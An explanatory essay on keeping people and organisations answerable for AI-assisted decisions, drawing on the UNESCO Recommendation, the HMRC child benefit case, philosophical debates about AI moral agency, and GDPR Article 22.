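# Keeping people responsible for decisions made with AI

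## What it means for people to stay responsible when AI helps decide

Human responsibility for AI is a principle of AI ethics and, increasingly, of law. Under it, people may use AI systems to decide and act, and in limited settings may let them run without approving each case, but people and organisations stay answerable for the results. Porter, Ryan and colleagues note in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) that most sets of ethical principles for AI stress the need to establish who is responsible. The clearest official statement is a text on AI ethics adopted in 2021 by the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture.

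The principle is easier to test with an invented case, in which a city benefits office uses an AI system to look for payments that should be stopped. Each month the system recommends stopping payments in 10,000 cases, and an official approves or rejects each recommendation. The software company that developed the system and supplies it under its own name is the provider, and the city that uses it is the deployer. In one case, the system treats a job that a mother lost in the spring as current and recommends stopping her family's payment. The official approves, and the family, which is still entitled to the money, falls behind on the rent.

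Who answers to the family? The official approved the recommendation. The city bought the system, set the official's workload and owes the benefit. The company built software that relied on an outdated record, which another agency had failed to update. The AI system made the recommendation, and many people in the family's position would simply say that the computer got it wrong.

### The UNESCO Recommendation

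Four paragraphs of UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) bear on the family's question. Under paragraph 35, governments should ensure that people can always trace ethical and legal responsibility "to physical persons or to existing legal entities". This applies at every stage of a system's life, from research to shutdown, and when somebody seeks a remedy. For the city, it mostly means that the family must be able to find a person or organisation responsible for each of the 10,000 recommendations. The word "existing" rules out making the AI system a new legal entity and sending the family to it.

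Paragraph 36 deals with ceding control, which means letting an AI system decide or act without a person approving each case. People may rely on AI "for reasons of efficacy", and may cede control in limited contexts, but the decision to do so stays with them. An AI system, in UNESCO's words, "can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability". (The same paragraph advises against ceding life-and-death decisions at all.)

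In an early draft of that paragraph, from May, UNESCO (2020) wrote that humans "would have to share control with AI systems". By September it had changed this to "would have to rely", and the adopted text reads "would choose to rely". The change to "choose" removes the excuse of necessity. A city that could not hire enough staff might say it had to hand its caseload to AI, but if it chose to do so, the family can ask why.

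Under paragraph 42, the ethical responsibility and liability for any decision that rests "in any way on an AI system" should ultimately fall on "AI actors", meaning anyone involved in at least one stage of the system's life cycle. UNESCO's list includes programmers, data scientists, end-users, companies, universities and public bodies. The official, the city and the software company therefore all count, and none of them can avoid responsibility by saying the system only gave advice. The adopted text adds a provision missing from the September 2020 draft, that responsibility should correspond to each actor's role in the life cycle. This is sensible, but UNESCO doesn't explain how to work out each actor's share, so a city and its supplier could both accept paragraph 42 and still disagree about what each owes the family.

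Paragraph 68 leaves that argument to national law. Member states should introduce liability rules where necessary or clarify the ones they have. Whatever rules they choose, final responsibility and accountability for outcomes must stay "with natural or legal persons", and AI systems should not be given legal personality, a position that some legal scholars dispute.

UNESCO also lists welfare as a use of AI that is sensitive for human rights, and asks governments that buy such systems to have oversight authorities monitor their social and economic effects. Someone in the mother's position should be able to learn the reasons for the decision and make her case to a designated staff member who can correct it.

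She could not sue the city based on any of this. UNESCO's General Conference adopted the Recommendation on 23 November 2021 for member states to apply "on a voluntary basis". In *UNESCO instruments*, the advocacy organisation Right to Education describes UNESCO's recommendations on schooling as non-binding but says states are politically and morally obliged to implement them. The AI Recommendation has much the same standing. Any enforceable rights the family has must come from domestic law or treaties, and the Recommendation does not change states' existing duties under international law.

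It has still had some influence. By November 2025, over 70 countries were carrying out the readiness assessment that UNESCO (2025) designed to help governments implement it. The assessment looks at a country's laws, skills, research funding and infrastructure, so a country can complete it without anyone checking whether a given benefits office can explain a decision. In October 2026, the UN Human Rights Council adopted its first detailed resolution devoted solely to AI and human rights. According to Yuval Shany's summary in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, the preamble lists UNESCO's work among its sources and calls for accountability, access to remedies and "meaningful human oversight". Human oversight here means that a person watches an AI system and has the power to correct, override or stop it.

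### Natural and legal persons

UNESCO's wording on human responsibility covers both natural and legal persons. In law, a natural person is a human being. A legal person is anything the law treats as having its own rights and duties, which here mainly means an organisation such as a company or a city. The city in the example can own buildings, sign a contract with the software company and be sued. The AI system can do none of these things. Porter and colleagues write that no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, and they conclude that such a system can have tasks but not legal duties.

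There are practical reasons to let organisations count as responsible. Several people contributed to the family's loss. An engineer decided how the software would read job records, a manager set the caseload, a procurement team accepted the contract terms, and the official clicked "approve". Blaming any one of them for the whole loss would be unfair, and an official on a city salary could hardly compensate everyone whom a faulty system hurt. The city can answer for all of these choices together and has a budget to draw on for compensation.

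Whether an organisation's responsibility counts as human responsibility depends on what one thinks an organisation is. Porter and colleagues treat an institution's moral agency as ultimately reducible to that of its individual members, who can choose to act otherwise. They admit that this simplifies how groups decide. On their view, a city's responsibility is indirectly human responsibility.

The distance can be a problem. In 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax office, used travel records from the Home Office, the interior ministry, to look for people who claimed child benefit after moving abroad. The National Audit Office, in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error in Child Benefit payments* (2026), describes the method as data matching and does not call it AI, but the process looks very similar to the invented example. When a computer match flagged a family, HMRC suspended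 the payment at once and wrote to ask the family to prove that it lived in the UK. HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries this way between August and October. The auditors estimated that 38% of cases were confirmed as ineligible, while 59% turned out to be eligible or dropped out after a check of payroll tax records.

During a pilot in 2024, experienced staff made that payroll check before contacting anyone, and it removed 12% of the matches. HMRC could not get the experienced staff it had planned to use for the full rollout, so it used temporary staff. It judged the check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. Staff made this decision at an operational level, without a formal risk assessment. HMRC had appointed no single senior owner for the scheme and was not required to tell the Home Office or the board that had approved the rollout. On a literal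 reading, the arrangement would meet UNESCO's paragraph 35 because a public body was answerable throughout, even though nobody at HMRC was responsible for asking whether moving the check was a good idea.

### Causing harm, being to blame, explaining and paying

The word "responsible" has several senses. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart separated them in the 1960s, and Porter and colleagues adapt his scheme to AI. Their version covers causation, the duties of a role, legal liability and moral responsibility. When a family has lost its benefit, it helps to ask separately who caused the harm, who is to blame for it, who has to explain it and who has to pay, because each answer can be a different party.

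Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* gives the example of a faulty gasket, which can be responsible for a car breaking down though nobody blames it. Porter and colleagues suggest a test that lawyers use, by which something is a cause if it is a necessary element in a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. In the benefits office, the set contains the outdated job record, the software's reading of it and the official's approval. Together they stop the payment, and without any one of them the other two would not be enough. Each is therefore a cause, and the AI system counts as one in the same way the people do.

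Blaming someone requires more than that. In the encyclopedia's example, people who say the captain was responsible for a shipwreck know that the weather and the rocks also contributed, but they single out the captain as the one who should answer for it. Whether that is fair usually depends on what the person could control and what they knew or should have known. An official who had the mother's dismissal letter on file and time to read it deserves blame for approving the stop. If the screen showed only a risk score and hundreds more cases were waiting, much of the blame shifts to the managers who designed the job that way.

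A person who is not to blame for a decision can still have a duty to explain it. Accountability here means the duty to explain and justify a decision to others who can impose consequences. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, argues that philosophers have tied responsibility too closely to blame. He sees its basic form as the ability to give an account of oneself, by offering either a justification or an excuse. The city can't justify stopping the payment, because the family was entitled to it. It could still offer an excuse, for instance that the official had good grounds for trusting the record. The city owes the family an account whether or not the family accepts the excuse.

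The explanation a responsible party owes also depends on who it is owed to. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on human-AI military teams, treats responsibility as a relation between parties, drawing on a 2023 declaration led by the philosopher Shannon Vallor. The city owes an account to the family, its auditors and its elected council, and each will want different things explained.

Finally, liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or accept a penalty. The city would normally owe the family its missing payments even if no one there was to blame. It might then try to recover some of the cost from the software company under their contract, but that dispute need not delay the family's money.

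In the HMRC affair, these kinds of responsibility fell on different people and organisations. The Home Office's matching was part of the cause, because people who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Ireland, over the land border, looked as if they had never returned. The obvious candidate for blame is the decision to drop the early payroll check, which was made by operational staff who were short of experienced colleagues. HMRC's head, John-Paul Marks, had to explain what happened, and he apologised after a committee of MPs called the approach "cavalier", according to the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*. By April 2026, HMRC had paid 51 claimants a total of only £3,200, about £63 each, under its own redress policy.

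When the National Audit Office asked about claimants' experience, HMRC pointed to the low level of complaints and compensation. This is weak evidence that there was little harm, because claimants had to show financial loss or distress to be compensated. HMRC also could not tell the auditors how long it had taken on average to restore a payment.

### Responsibility after handing over control

The benefits office has so far used its system for advice, which means the system recommends and a person decides each case. Under shared control, a person and the system both shape the decision. For example, the system selects the evidence and an official sets the amount. Under ceded control, the system stops a payment without a person's approval. UNESCO's May 2020 draft grouped sharing and ceding control in one sentence, but they put people in quite different positions.

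Suppose the city now drops the approval step. The official no longer helps cause the next wrongful stop and can't sensibly take the blame for it, but the city must still pay compensation. The law has long treated employers this way. An employer can owe compensation for harm that a worker does on the job, even if the employer wasn't there and didn't order it. Porter and colleagues treat causation as a condition of legal liability, but *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on responsibility for safety-critical AI, allows an exception for vicarious responsibility, where one party is responsible without having helped cause the harm.

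The comparison with employees is limited because a victim can also sue the employee, and others can blame them. A closer comparison is a dangerous animal, which can't be sued or blamed. In England, the Animals Act 1971 makes the keeper of an animal of a dangerous species liable for the damage it does, with a few exceptions, however careful the keeper was. Keepers are responsible because they chose to keep the animal, even though they don't control it moment by moment.

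Both examples are about paying, which doesn't imply blame. A careful keeper whose tiger escapes in an earthquake may owe damages but deserve no reproach. Someone can still be to blame for the earlier choice, though. Aristotle counted drunkenness among the conditions that impair choice, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a person may be at fault for getting into such a condition. Ceding control can be similar. Once the city lets the system stop payments by itself, no official chooses to cut off this particular family, but somebody chose to remove the approval step. The family can ask who that was and what they knew at the time about the system's mistakes.

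## Why people and organisations should answer, not the AI system

Suppose the city tells the mother only that the computer got it wrong. This partly explains what happened, but she would probably feel that nobody had answered her. Four arguments support that reaction. One is about what AI systems lack. The other three are about what people and organisations owe, and they depend much less on how capable AI systems become.

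### Blaming an AI system

The most familiar argument is about capacity. Its premises are that blame and punishment make sense only for someone who can grasp reasons and be affected by a sanction, and that AI systems do not meet these conditions. If both premises hold, blaming the software for stopping the family's payment is as confused as blaming the gasket in a broken-down car.

Showing that the software is not to blame does not show that the official, the city or the company is at fault, because sometimes nobody is to blame, as with a hurricane. Holding them responsible requires a separate reason.

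Some philosophers argue that AI systems lack the capacities needed to be held responsible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), some critics say that nobody can punish a computer because it cannot suffer, while others say that it does not understand the moral statements it processes. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* emphasises consciousness, and treats praise and censure as rational responses only to beings that can feel states like pride and shame.

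Deborah Johnson gives a more detailed argument in *Computer systems* (2006), using the standard account of action. On this account, an agent has beliefs, desires and an intention, which cause it to do something that affects someone who can benefit or suffer. Johnson grants that computers meet most of these conditions. The benefits system has internal states, they cause it to recommend a stop, and the stop hurts a family. But the system lacks what she calls an "intending to act", which comes from freedom. Because of this freedom, two men might have the same beliefs and desires about a woman and the same gun within reach, and only one of them might pick it up.

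Johnson admits that this freedom is somewhat mysterious, which makes it an awkward basis for separating people from computers. Some computer systems are non-deterministic, meaning that their earlier states do not fix what they do next. She replies that we cannot know whether this resembles human freedom. Her reply is fair, but it doesn't establish her conclusion that computers can never be moral agents on their own.

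The philosopher Christian List proposes a less mysterious test in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024). He says a system has free will if the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as pursuing goals, choosing between real alternatives and controlling what it does. A thermostat fails this test because a mechanical explanation is simpler and works just as well, but a complicated AI system might pass. List adds that moral responsibility requires a capacity for moral judgement as well as free will.

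*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) points out that the law routinely infers or imputes intent to serve a purpose, rather than treating it simply as a report on someone's inner life. A machine's lack of a mind therefore doesn't decide how the law should treat what it does.

A different problem with requiring that a sanction hurt is that this would excuse cities as well as software. A city has no feelings, yet courts order cities to pay damages. A defender can reply that penalties on a city affect people, because managers lose part of their budgets and councillors may lose their seats. I think this reply works, but it makes the city's responsibility depend on the people who run it. Deleting a program would affect the people who run it only by taking the program away from them.

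### Correcting a system without blaming it

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, try to avoid the question of minds. They argue that whether something is an agent depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to look at. At a given level, something is an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without an outside trigger and can alter the rules by which it changes. It is a moral agent if it can do good or evil. An observer sets a threshold for its behaviour, and the agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any of them violates it. For the benefits office, the threshold might be that the system never stops a payment because of an outdated job record. On this account, a system that breaks this rule has acted badly, regardless of its internal processes.

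Floridi and Sanders then separate accountability from responsibility by comparing artificial agents to dogs. A dog can damage property or help to save a life, and people correct it without thinking it morally responsible. They would treat artificial agents the same way, modifying or deleting those that behave badly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they see a practical benefit in this because investigators would feel less pressure to find a human culprit "at any cost".

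Repairing the software quickly may help the next family more than a long search for someone to blame. But accountability usually includes a duty to explain oneself, which a dog does not have. Floridi and Sanders describe something closer to maintenance. Somebody still has to notice the fault, pay for the repair and make amends to the family that has already missed its rent.

Johnson replies that their method lets the observer leave out the people. She describes a child who steps on a landmine years after a battle. No soldier is nearby, nobody meant to kill the child, and the mine goes off by itself. It would still be a mistake to study the mine alone, because a designer built it to explode under pressure and soldiers chose the field. Johnson says the same of a program that learns for itself how to break into computers. Its designer and user may not know exactly what it does, but to her this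 only means they are taking a risk. On that view, a city that buys unpredictable software can't later use its unpredictability as an excuse.

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* uses Floridi and Sanders's own idea of levels of abstraction to argue against them. A system may look independent to its user, while its designer can see a fixed table of instructions that controls it. The paper concludes that such a system is not a moral agent and that its designer bears full responsibility. The argument applies less well to a system that rewrites its own instructions, but Johnson's point about risk covers that case.

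### Treating an AI system like an organisation

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) makes the most developed case for letting AI systems answer. List starts with organisations. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the law held nobody adequately responsible. List thinks the company itself should have answered, and that this would have avoided a responsibility gap, in which someone should be responsible for a harm but nobody can fairly be held responsible. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) argues that a group's responsibility can go beyond that of its members.

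He sets three conditions for being fit to bear responsibility:

- **Moral agency:** it can judge what is right or wrong and respond to those judgements.
- **Knowledge:** it has, or can reasonably get, the information it needs to assess its choices.
- **Control:** it has enough control to choose between its options.

A well-run company can meet these conditions through its procedures, for instance with a compliance department or an ethics committee. Outsiders can then challenge it with reasons and get reasons back, which List, following the philosopher Philip Pettit, calls being "conversable". List sees no reason in principle why a machine could not do the same, though he does not claim that any existing system is truly conversable. He also avoids calling something responsible merely because doing so would fill a gap in responsibility.

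List proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or at least their legal representatives, are fit to bear responsibility. They might need assets or insurance to do so. In his view, nobody should be able to avoid responsibility by saying "the algorithm did it". A city that followed his advice would have to show that its software met all three conditions or take on the responsibility itself.

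Critics have challenged both the proposal and the analogy. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, considers the demand for "moral" AI too onerous, because it is technically difficult to meet and there are other ways to check quality. He adds that transferring responsibility to a representative works only if there are already good reasons to hold groups responsible, so AI needs no special rules on this point. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, questions whether groups exist as agents. If they don't, List cannot use group responsibility as a model for AI responsibility. The city would still be responsible, but only in Porter and colleagues' reduced sense, that its members are responsible.

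List himself raises a point that I think is more damaging. An organisation may respond to reasons only because some of its members do. He says this does not matter as long as the organisation as a whole responds. But the mother persuades the city by persuading somebody who works there, and the software has no members to persuade. List accepts that a machine would need some other mechanism for responding to reasons. Until someone builds one and shows that it works, the analogy with companies gives little reason to treat the benefits system as responsible.

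The analogy may also weaken as organisations replace their staff with AI. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* imagines a future Boeing with many AI engineers, managers and inspectors, and warns against assuming that we can hold such a group responsible in the way we would a group of people. A benefits office with one manager and many AI systems would still belong to a city that the family could sue, but it would have far fewer people to persuade.

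List also compares AI designers with parents, who normally do not answer for what their adult children do. The comparison fits the city poorly, because parents do not rent out or reprogram their adult children. Employers are a better comparison, because their workers are full moral agents and the employer can still have to pay for what they do. So even if the software one day met all of List's conditions, the city could still owe the family its money.

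### Owing the family reasons

The argument from answerability focuses more on the person harmed by a decision than on the AI system. For philosophers such as T.M. Scanlon and Angela Smith, being responsible for something means, roughly, that others can ask you to justify it. Whoever harms people by a decision owes them reasons for it, and those reasons must come from a party with the standing to defend the decision as its own, admit that it was wrong and put it right. An AI system has no such standing, so a person or an organisation must answer for the decision.

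Buddeberg (2026) develops this idea of responsibility in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. She includes a duty to act, even before anyone complains, in ways one could justify to the people affected. Others can also demand this justification on their behalf, so a charity could put the mother's questions to the city.

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, sees responsibility as a matter of relationships. As Giessler (2026) summarises his view, a person who is harmed needs a party she can confront and a form of explanation that both sides share. An AI system cannot receive a moral claim, and the people behind it may be too far away to confront.

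AI systems are good at giving reasons. The benefits system could write the mother a clear letter listing the records it used and the rule it applied, and the letter might be better than one a tired official would write. But she may accept the explanation and still object that the rule is unfair to people who lose work in the spring. The software can write a thoughtful reply, but it can't commit the city to a new rule.

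Some human officials also fail this test. If nobody can understand how an AI system reached a result, Buddeberg argues, a person placed in the process cannot justify the result either, and can at best explain why the organisation uses the system. An official who approves a stop after seeing only a risk score is in this position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related shift in the automated handling of benefits, taxes and student loans, where power has moved from front-line officials to the managers and computer experts who turn policy into code. The staff whom citizens meet have little chance to question or change a decision. The person who owes the mother reasons may well be a manager or computer expert she cannot reach by ringing the office.

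For many purposes, it is enough for an organisation to publish its reasons, reopen a case and correct a record. But HMRC's apology over child benefit would have been worth very little if software had generated it and nobody at HMRC had stood behind it. Unlike the next two arguments, the argument from answerability therefore gives a reason to insist on a human being who can speak for the organisation.

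### Making the right party bear the cost

The people who choose an AI system, gain from it and can change it also decide how much care to take with it. They will generally take more care if they bear the consequences of its mistakes. Holding the system responsible instead would spare them those consequences, so they should be the ones held responsible. This argument is based on incentives and doesn't depend on who deserves blame.

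Joanna Bryson argues in *How do we hold AI itself accountable?* that human justice is designed for societies of organisms like ourselves and cannot dissuade artefacts. A bioethicist writing in Undark (2026) worries that if the law gave AI systems even limited personhood, people could engage in "responsibility laundering", in which the person who set up a system blames the system.

Engineers can retrain a model after a mistake, and this may work better than fining a manager. But retraining takes money and staff time, and the software company has to decide to do it. The family needs the company or the city to have a reason to pay for the work.

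An organisation is usually the right one to hold responsible, since it can get the software changed and a single official can't. Where truly responsible AI is unrealistic, List supports strict liability, under which owners or operators pay for harm even if they were not at fault. He expects this to encourage safer systems and to make owners buy insurance.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that costs change behaviour, which is especially doubtful in a public body. A city pays compensation with taxpayers' money, so the manager who removed the checks may never notice. The cost may also be too small to matter. HMRC's redress in the child benefit affair came to about 13p per enquiry, which is too little to make anyone bring back a payroll check. A government therefore has to charge the right party and make the charge large enough for somebody to feel it.

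### Being able to vote them out or sue them

When the city stops a family's income, it uses public power. In a democracy, citizens must be able to remove the people who hold such power or challenge them in court, and they cannot do either to software. According to the argument from legitimacy, the power and the duty to answer for it must therefore stay with officials and public bodies that citizens can remove or challenge. Bryson (2026) connects legal personality to democracy in the title of an online essay, *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*.

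Citizens do not elect benefits officials either. They elect a council, which appoints managers, who supervise the staff. Software could also sit at the bottom of this chain, and a council might find it easier to switch off a program than to dismiss a civil servant. The argument therefore leaves room for AI in the benefits office, but it rules out a contract that stops the city from finding out how the software ranks families or from changing it. Similarly, some American judges have used risk scores in sentencing without fully understanding how a company's proprietary algorithm calculated them.

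Bryson also argued, in the abstract of a 2025 talk at the University of Hong Kong, that a bureaucracy's security and reliability depend on the diversity of interests within it, because this diversity helps to police corruption. A group of officials is likely to include someone who will object to an unlawful instruction or tell a journalist about it. If a single model handles every case and follows the instruction in one, it may well follow it in the rest.

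An organisation can satisfy the need for legitimacy, because the family can sue the city and voters can replace the council. The argument from legitimacy applies much less to private power. If a shop uses AI to reject a job applicant, nobody can vote the manager out, so the applicant has to rely on the shop's duty to give reasons and the threat that it will have to pay damages.

### Spreading responsibility over a network

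All of this assumes the family can identify someone to answer. Some philosophers think responsibility for AI belongs to a whole network. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, shows why. In the 1980s it gave six patients massive overdoses and contributed to three deaths. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up of earlier accidents. Investigators struggled to blame any single person, because one failure might have been harmless without the others.

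In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi says that when a harm is just the sum of wrongs by individual people, sharing out responsibility is difficult in practice but not in principle. He is more interested in networks of people, programs and mixtures of the two, and spreads responsibility across them. Brey (2014) also looks at the wider structure, but treats artefacts as factors in what happens, not as moral agents.

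The network view describes the causes of harm well, but it becomes a problem when everyone's share of responsibility is too small to matter, which Floridi has called "responsibility evaporation". In Giessler's summary, the user wanted the goal but not the harm, the operator set up the system but did not choose the specific act, and the developer built the system but did not build in this behaviour. Each is a little responsible, but none of them does anything about the harm. Adding the AI system to the network makes this worse, because it can't pay for its share of the harm or apologise for it.

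Buddeberg makes better use of shared responsibility by drawing on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who thought that everyone who takes part in an unjust system, including its victims, shares the task of changing it, according to their position and power. Young meant this to supplement individual liability, not replace it. In the benefits office case, engineers, officials, councillors and voters would share the task of fixing a system that keeps cutting off the wrong families. The mother could still claim all her compensation from the city, rather than having to collect a little from each of them.

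### If AI systems become better at reasoning

Progress in AI could weaken the capacity argument more than the others. Language models can already discuss moral reasons at length, and in this respect they seem more conversable than the systems List had in mind in 2021. List also cites research suggesting that some models form internal representations of space and time, and says many systems are now worth describing as agents with something like beliefs and goals.

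One important objection he mentions is that a model may answer inconsistently when different people ask or when the wording changes. If the benefits system gave the mother one reason and her lawyer another, it would be hard to say that either was the system's own reason. Developers may well fix this and build a system that can grasp and give reasons, but reasoning well would not give it anything to lose. The capacity argument would then depend on whether the machine was conscious or could care about a sanction. I doubt that anyone could settle this for a benefits office, so it would be unwise to base the whole principle on that argument.

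In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, Bryson argues that societies must choose whether AI systems should count as moral agents, because they make both their machines and their ethics. She assumes that people could quite possibly build systems with the capacities needed for moral agency, but sees no coherent reason to do so. The choice may be less free than she suggests. Researchers in machine ethics want systems to reason about right and wrong so that they treat people better, and a developer who succeeds may produce some of the capacities that Bryson would rather leave out.

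If AI systems improved, the city could authorise one to hear the mother's objection and restore her payment within minutes, and she might prefer this to waiting for an official. She could still ask why the city used the system and who chose its rules, and the people and organisations that made those choices should answer for them, however well the system worked.

The argument from incentives would hold for as long as people own AI systems and can change them. It would not apply to a system that nobody owned or controlled, which is a good reason not to put such a system in charge of benefits.

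Legitimacy depends least on what the AI system can do. Even when people argued that wise kings should rule, their subjects still wanted a way to remove them. The same concern applies when people argue that an AI system should decide because it makes better decisions than officials.

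## Deciding which decisions only people may make

A reserved decision is one that a person must make, however well an AI system might make it. Cases that the city reserves for its officials take longer, and if the software is more accurate than they are, some families will lose money because a person decided. A good reason for reserving a decision must therefore still hold if the software is better at making it.

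### Five tests for a reserved decision

UNESCO's Recommendation offers two tests. Under paragraph 36, people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI "as a rule", which leaves room for exceptions. In paragraph 26, UNESCO goes further and wants a human being to have the final say on any decision whose effects could be "irreversible or difficult to reverse". That would probably include an eviction. UNESCO opposes any use of AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, even if a person signs off the results.

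In data protection law, the test is whether a decision seriously affects somebody's rights or circumstances, such as refusing them a benefit. Recommending a film usually doesn't meet that test. Other decisions call for mercy, or at least for a judgement about a particular person, and many people think only a human can give either.

That leaves the choice of goals, as opposed to the means of reaching them. Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, drew a similar line between deciding and choosing in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He saw deciding as a kind of calculation that a programmer could in principle hand to a machine, and choosing as a matter of judgement, which draws on people's feelings and the lives they have led. Weizenbaum was arguing with colleagues such as John McCarthy, who asked what judges know that nobody could tell a computer,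 and answered "nothing". Weizenbaum found the question itself obscene. He thought there were tasks, such as judging, that computers ought not to do even if they could do them well.

In the benefits office, working out whether a family's income is over the limit is deciding, while setting how many families the city is willing to cut off by mistake to catch one overpayment is choosing. With 10,000 recommendations a month, each percentage point of error affects 100 households, and no amount of data can show whether that is too many. Small technical settings often contain choices like this. An engineer who sets how old a job record can be before the software ignores it is also choosing, perhaps without realising it, which families the city will wrongly suspect.

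The five tests give different answers for different decisions:

| Test | Stopping a benefit | Sentencing an offender | Triage of patients | Choosing a military target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life or death | Rarely | Only with a death penalty | Often | Yes |
| Irreversible | Partly: the city can repay money but not undo an eviction | Yes: nobody can give back years in prison | Often | Yes |
| Affects rights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
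| Needs mercy or judgement of the individual | Sometimes, as when illness made a parent miss a deadline | Yes | Less: similar patients should get similar care | Disputed |
| Sets goals | When the city writes its rules | Partly: the judge weighs punishment against rehabilitation | When doctors set priorities | Yes: someone must weigh military gain against civilian deaths |

Whether a decision affects people's rights is too broad a test to use alone. All four decisions meet it, and so does every routine payment the city makes on time. Lawmakers who rely on this test have had to add exceptions.

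How easily a decision can be reversed depends partly on the city. If it kept paying families while they appealed, it could easily undo a mistaken decision to stop their payments. HMRC withheld child benefit while families appealed, and it didn't know how long it took on average to correct its mistakes.

The need for mercy is easiest to see in sentencing. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made death the automatic sentence for first-degree murder. In the lead opinion, three justices objected that the law treated offenders as a "faceless, undifferentiated mass". North Carolina hadn't used a computer, but a computer could have applied its rule, and the same objection would cover software that sentenced people this way.

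Human mercy is uneven, though. For a 1974 study of sentencing, Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge gave 50 federal judges the same case files. The judges' sentences for one extortionist ranged from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. A defendant given the harshest of those sentences might well prefer a formula. The Wisconsin Supreme Court reached a compromise in *State v. Loomis* (2016), ruling that a judge may consult a risk score but may not let it determine the sentence.

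The city might do better to let the software continue or restore benefit payments without asking anybody, and allow only people to stop them. Wrongly continuing a payment can also hurt the family, since the city might later ask for the money back, but they would at least have had it when the rent was due.

Triage, broadly the ranking of patients for scarce treatment, shows why the choice of goals deserves its own test. Since 2018 a formula has ranked many of the adults waiting for a donated liver in the UK. It estimates how much longer each patient would live with the transplant than without it, but counts only the first five years. A 25-year-old who might gain 40 years therefore gets credit for five at most. Whether to count the other 35 is a question of fairness, which patients and the public can debate without knowing any statistics. Once people have agreed on an answer, software can do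 the ranking, even at night when it would be hard to assemble a committee.

### Brakes and defibrillators

Read literally, a ban on letting machines make life-and-death decisions would cover equipment that almost nobody wants to give up. Automatic emergency braking slows a car when its sensors detect a likely collision and the driver has not reacted. An implanted defibrillator shocks the heart when it detects a lethal rhythm, often as the patient is losing consciousness. If a person had to approve each of these actions, they would often come too late.

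In both cases, people set the policy beforehand and the device carries it out. This explains the devices better than treating them as exceptions, which UNESCO's wording "as a rule" would allow but which would not help anyone judge the next device. Cardiologists choose the heart rate at which a defibrillator should act and how long it should wait. In the MADIT-RIT trial, which Arthur Moss and colleagues published in 2012, doctors programmed the devices of 1,500 patients in different ways. Devices that acted only at 200 beats a minute or more gave 79% less inappropriate treatment than devices with the conventional setting, which started at 170, and 55% fewer of the patients died. Choosing the threshold was itself a life-and-death decision, which people made and then improved by testing alternatives.

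On this reading, UNESCO's rule forbids machines to make policy about life and death but allows them to act on a policy that people have made. This fits the rest of paragraph 36, under which the decision to cede control stays with people. But taken alone, this reading would also allow an autonomous weapon if a general had written down whom it could kill. It also matters that a defibrillator, unlike such a weapon, exists to save the person it acts on, and that this person agreed to have it. Emergency braking protects the people inside the car and usually those in front of it too.

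The distinction between action and policy also blurs when a system learns from examples. Suppose the city's software learned from old case files which families to cut off. Nobody approved a threshold, so the software in effect makes policy as it works through its 10,000 cases. The city could still run the system on test cases, see which families lose their money, and adopt or reject the result as its policy, much as the cardiologists did. But this takes work, and a city that skips it may not realize that it has handed over the policy as well as the individual decisions.

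### What data protection law reserves

The best-known legal reservation is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
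- A law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

The mother did not consent to losing her money, and her benefit isn't a contract. If the city were in the EU, it could therefore stop her payments automatically only under a law that authorised this. Article 22 lets elected lawmakers allow such decisions to be automated but makes them responsible for that choice, which is close to what the argument from legitimacy would require.

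The word "solely" seemed to let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve". In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled out one version of this in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had given a lender a customer's score, and the lender had then refused the customer a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, the customer would be left without an explanation, because the agency could decline to explain a decision it had not made and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. By the same reasoning, a recommendation that the city's officials nearly always followed could count as the decision, even with an official's name on it.

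The European Commission has proposed making automated decisions easier. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objects that this would move away from a general ban. Member states also seem to have had doubts. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, analysed an early compromise text in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), and the proposed changes to the structure of Article 22 appeared to have been removed.

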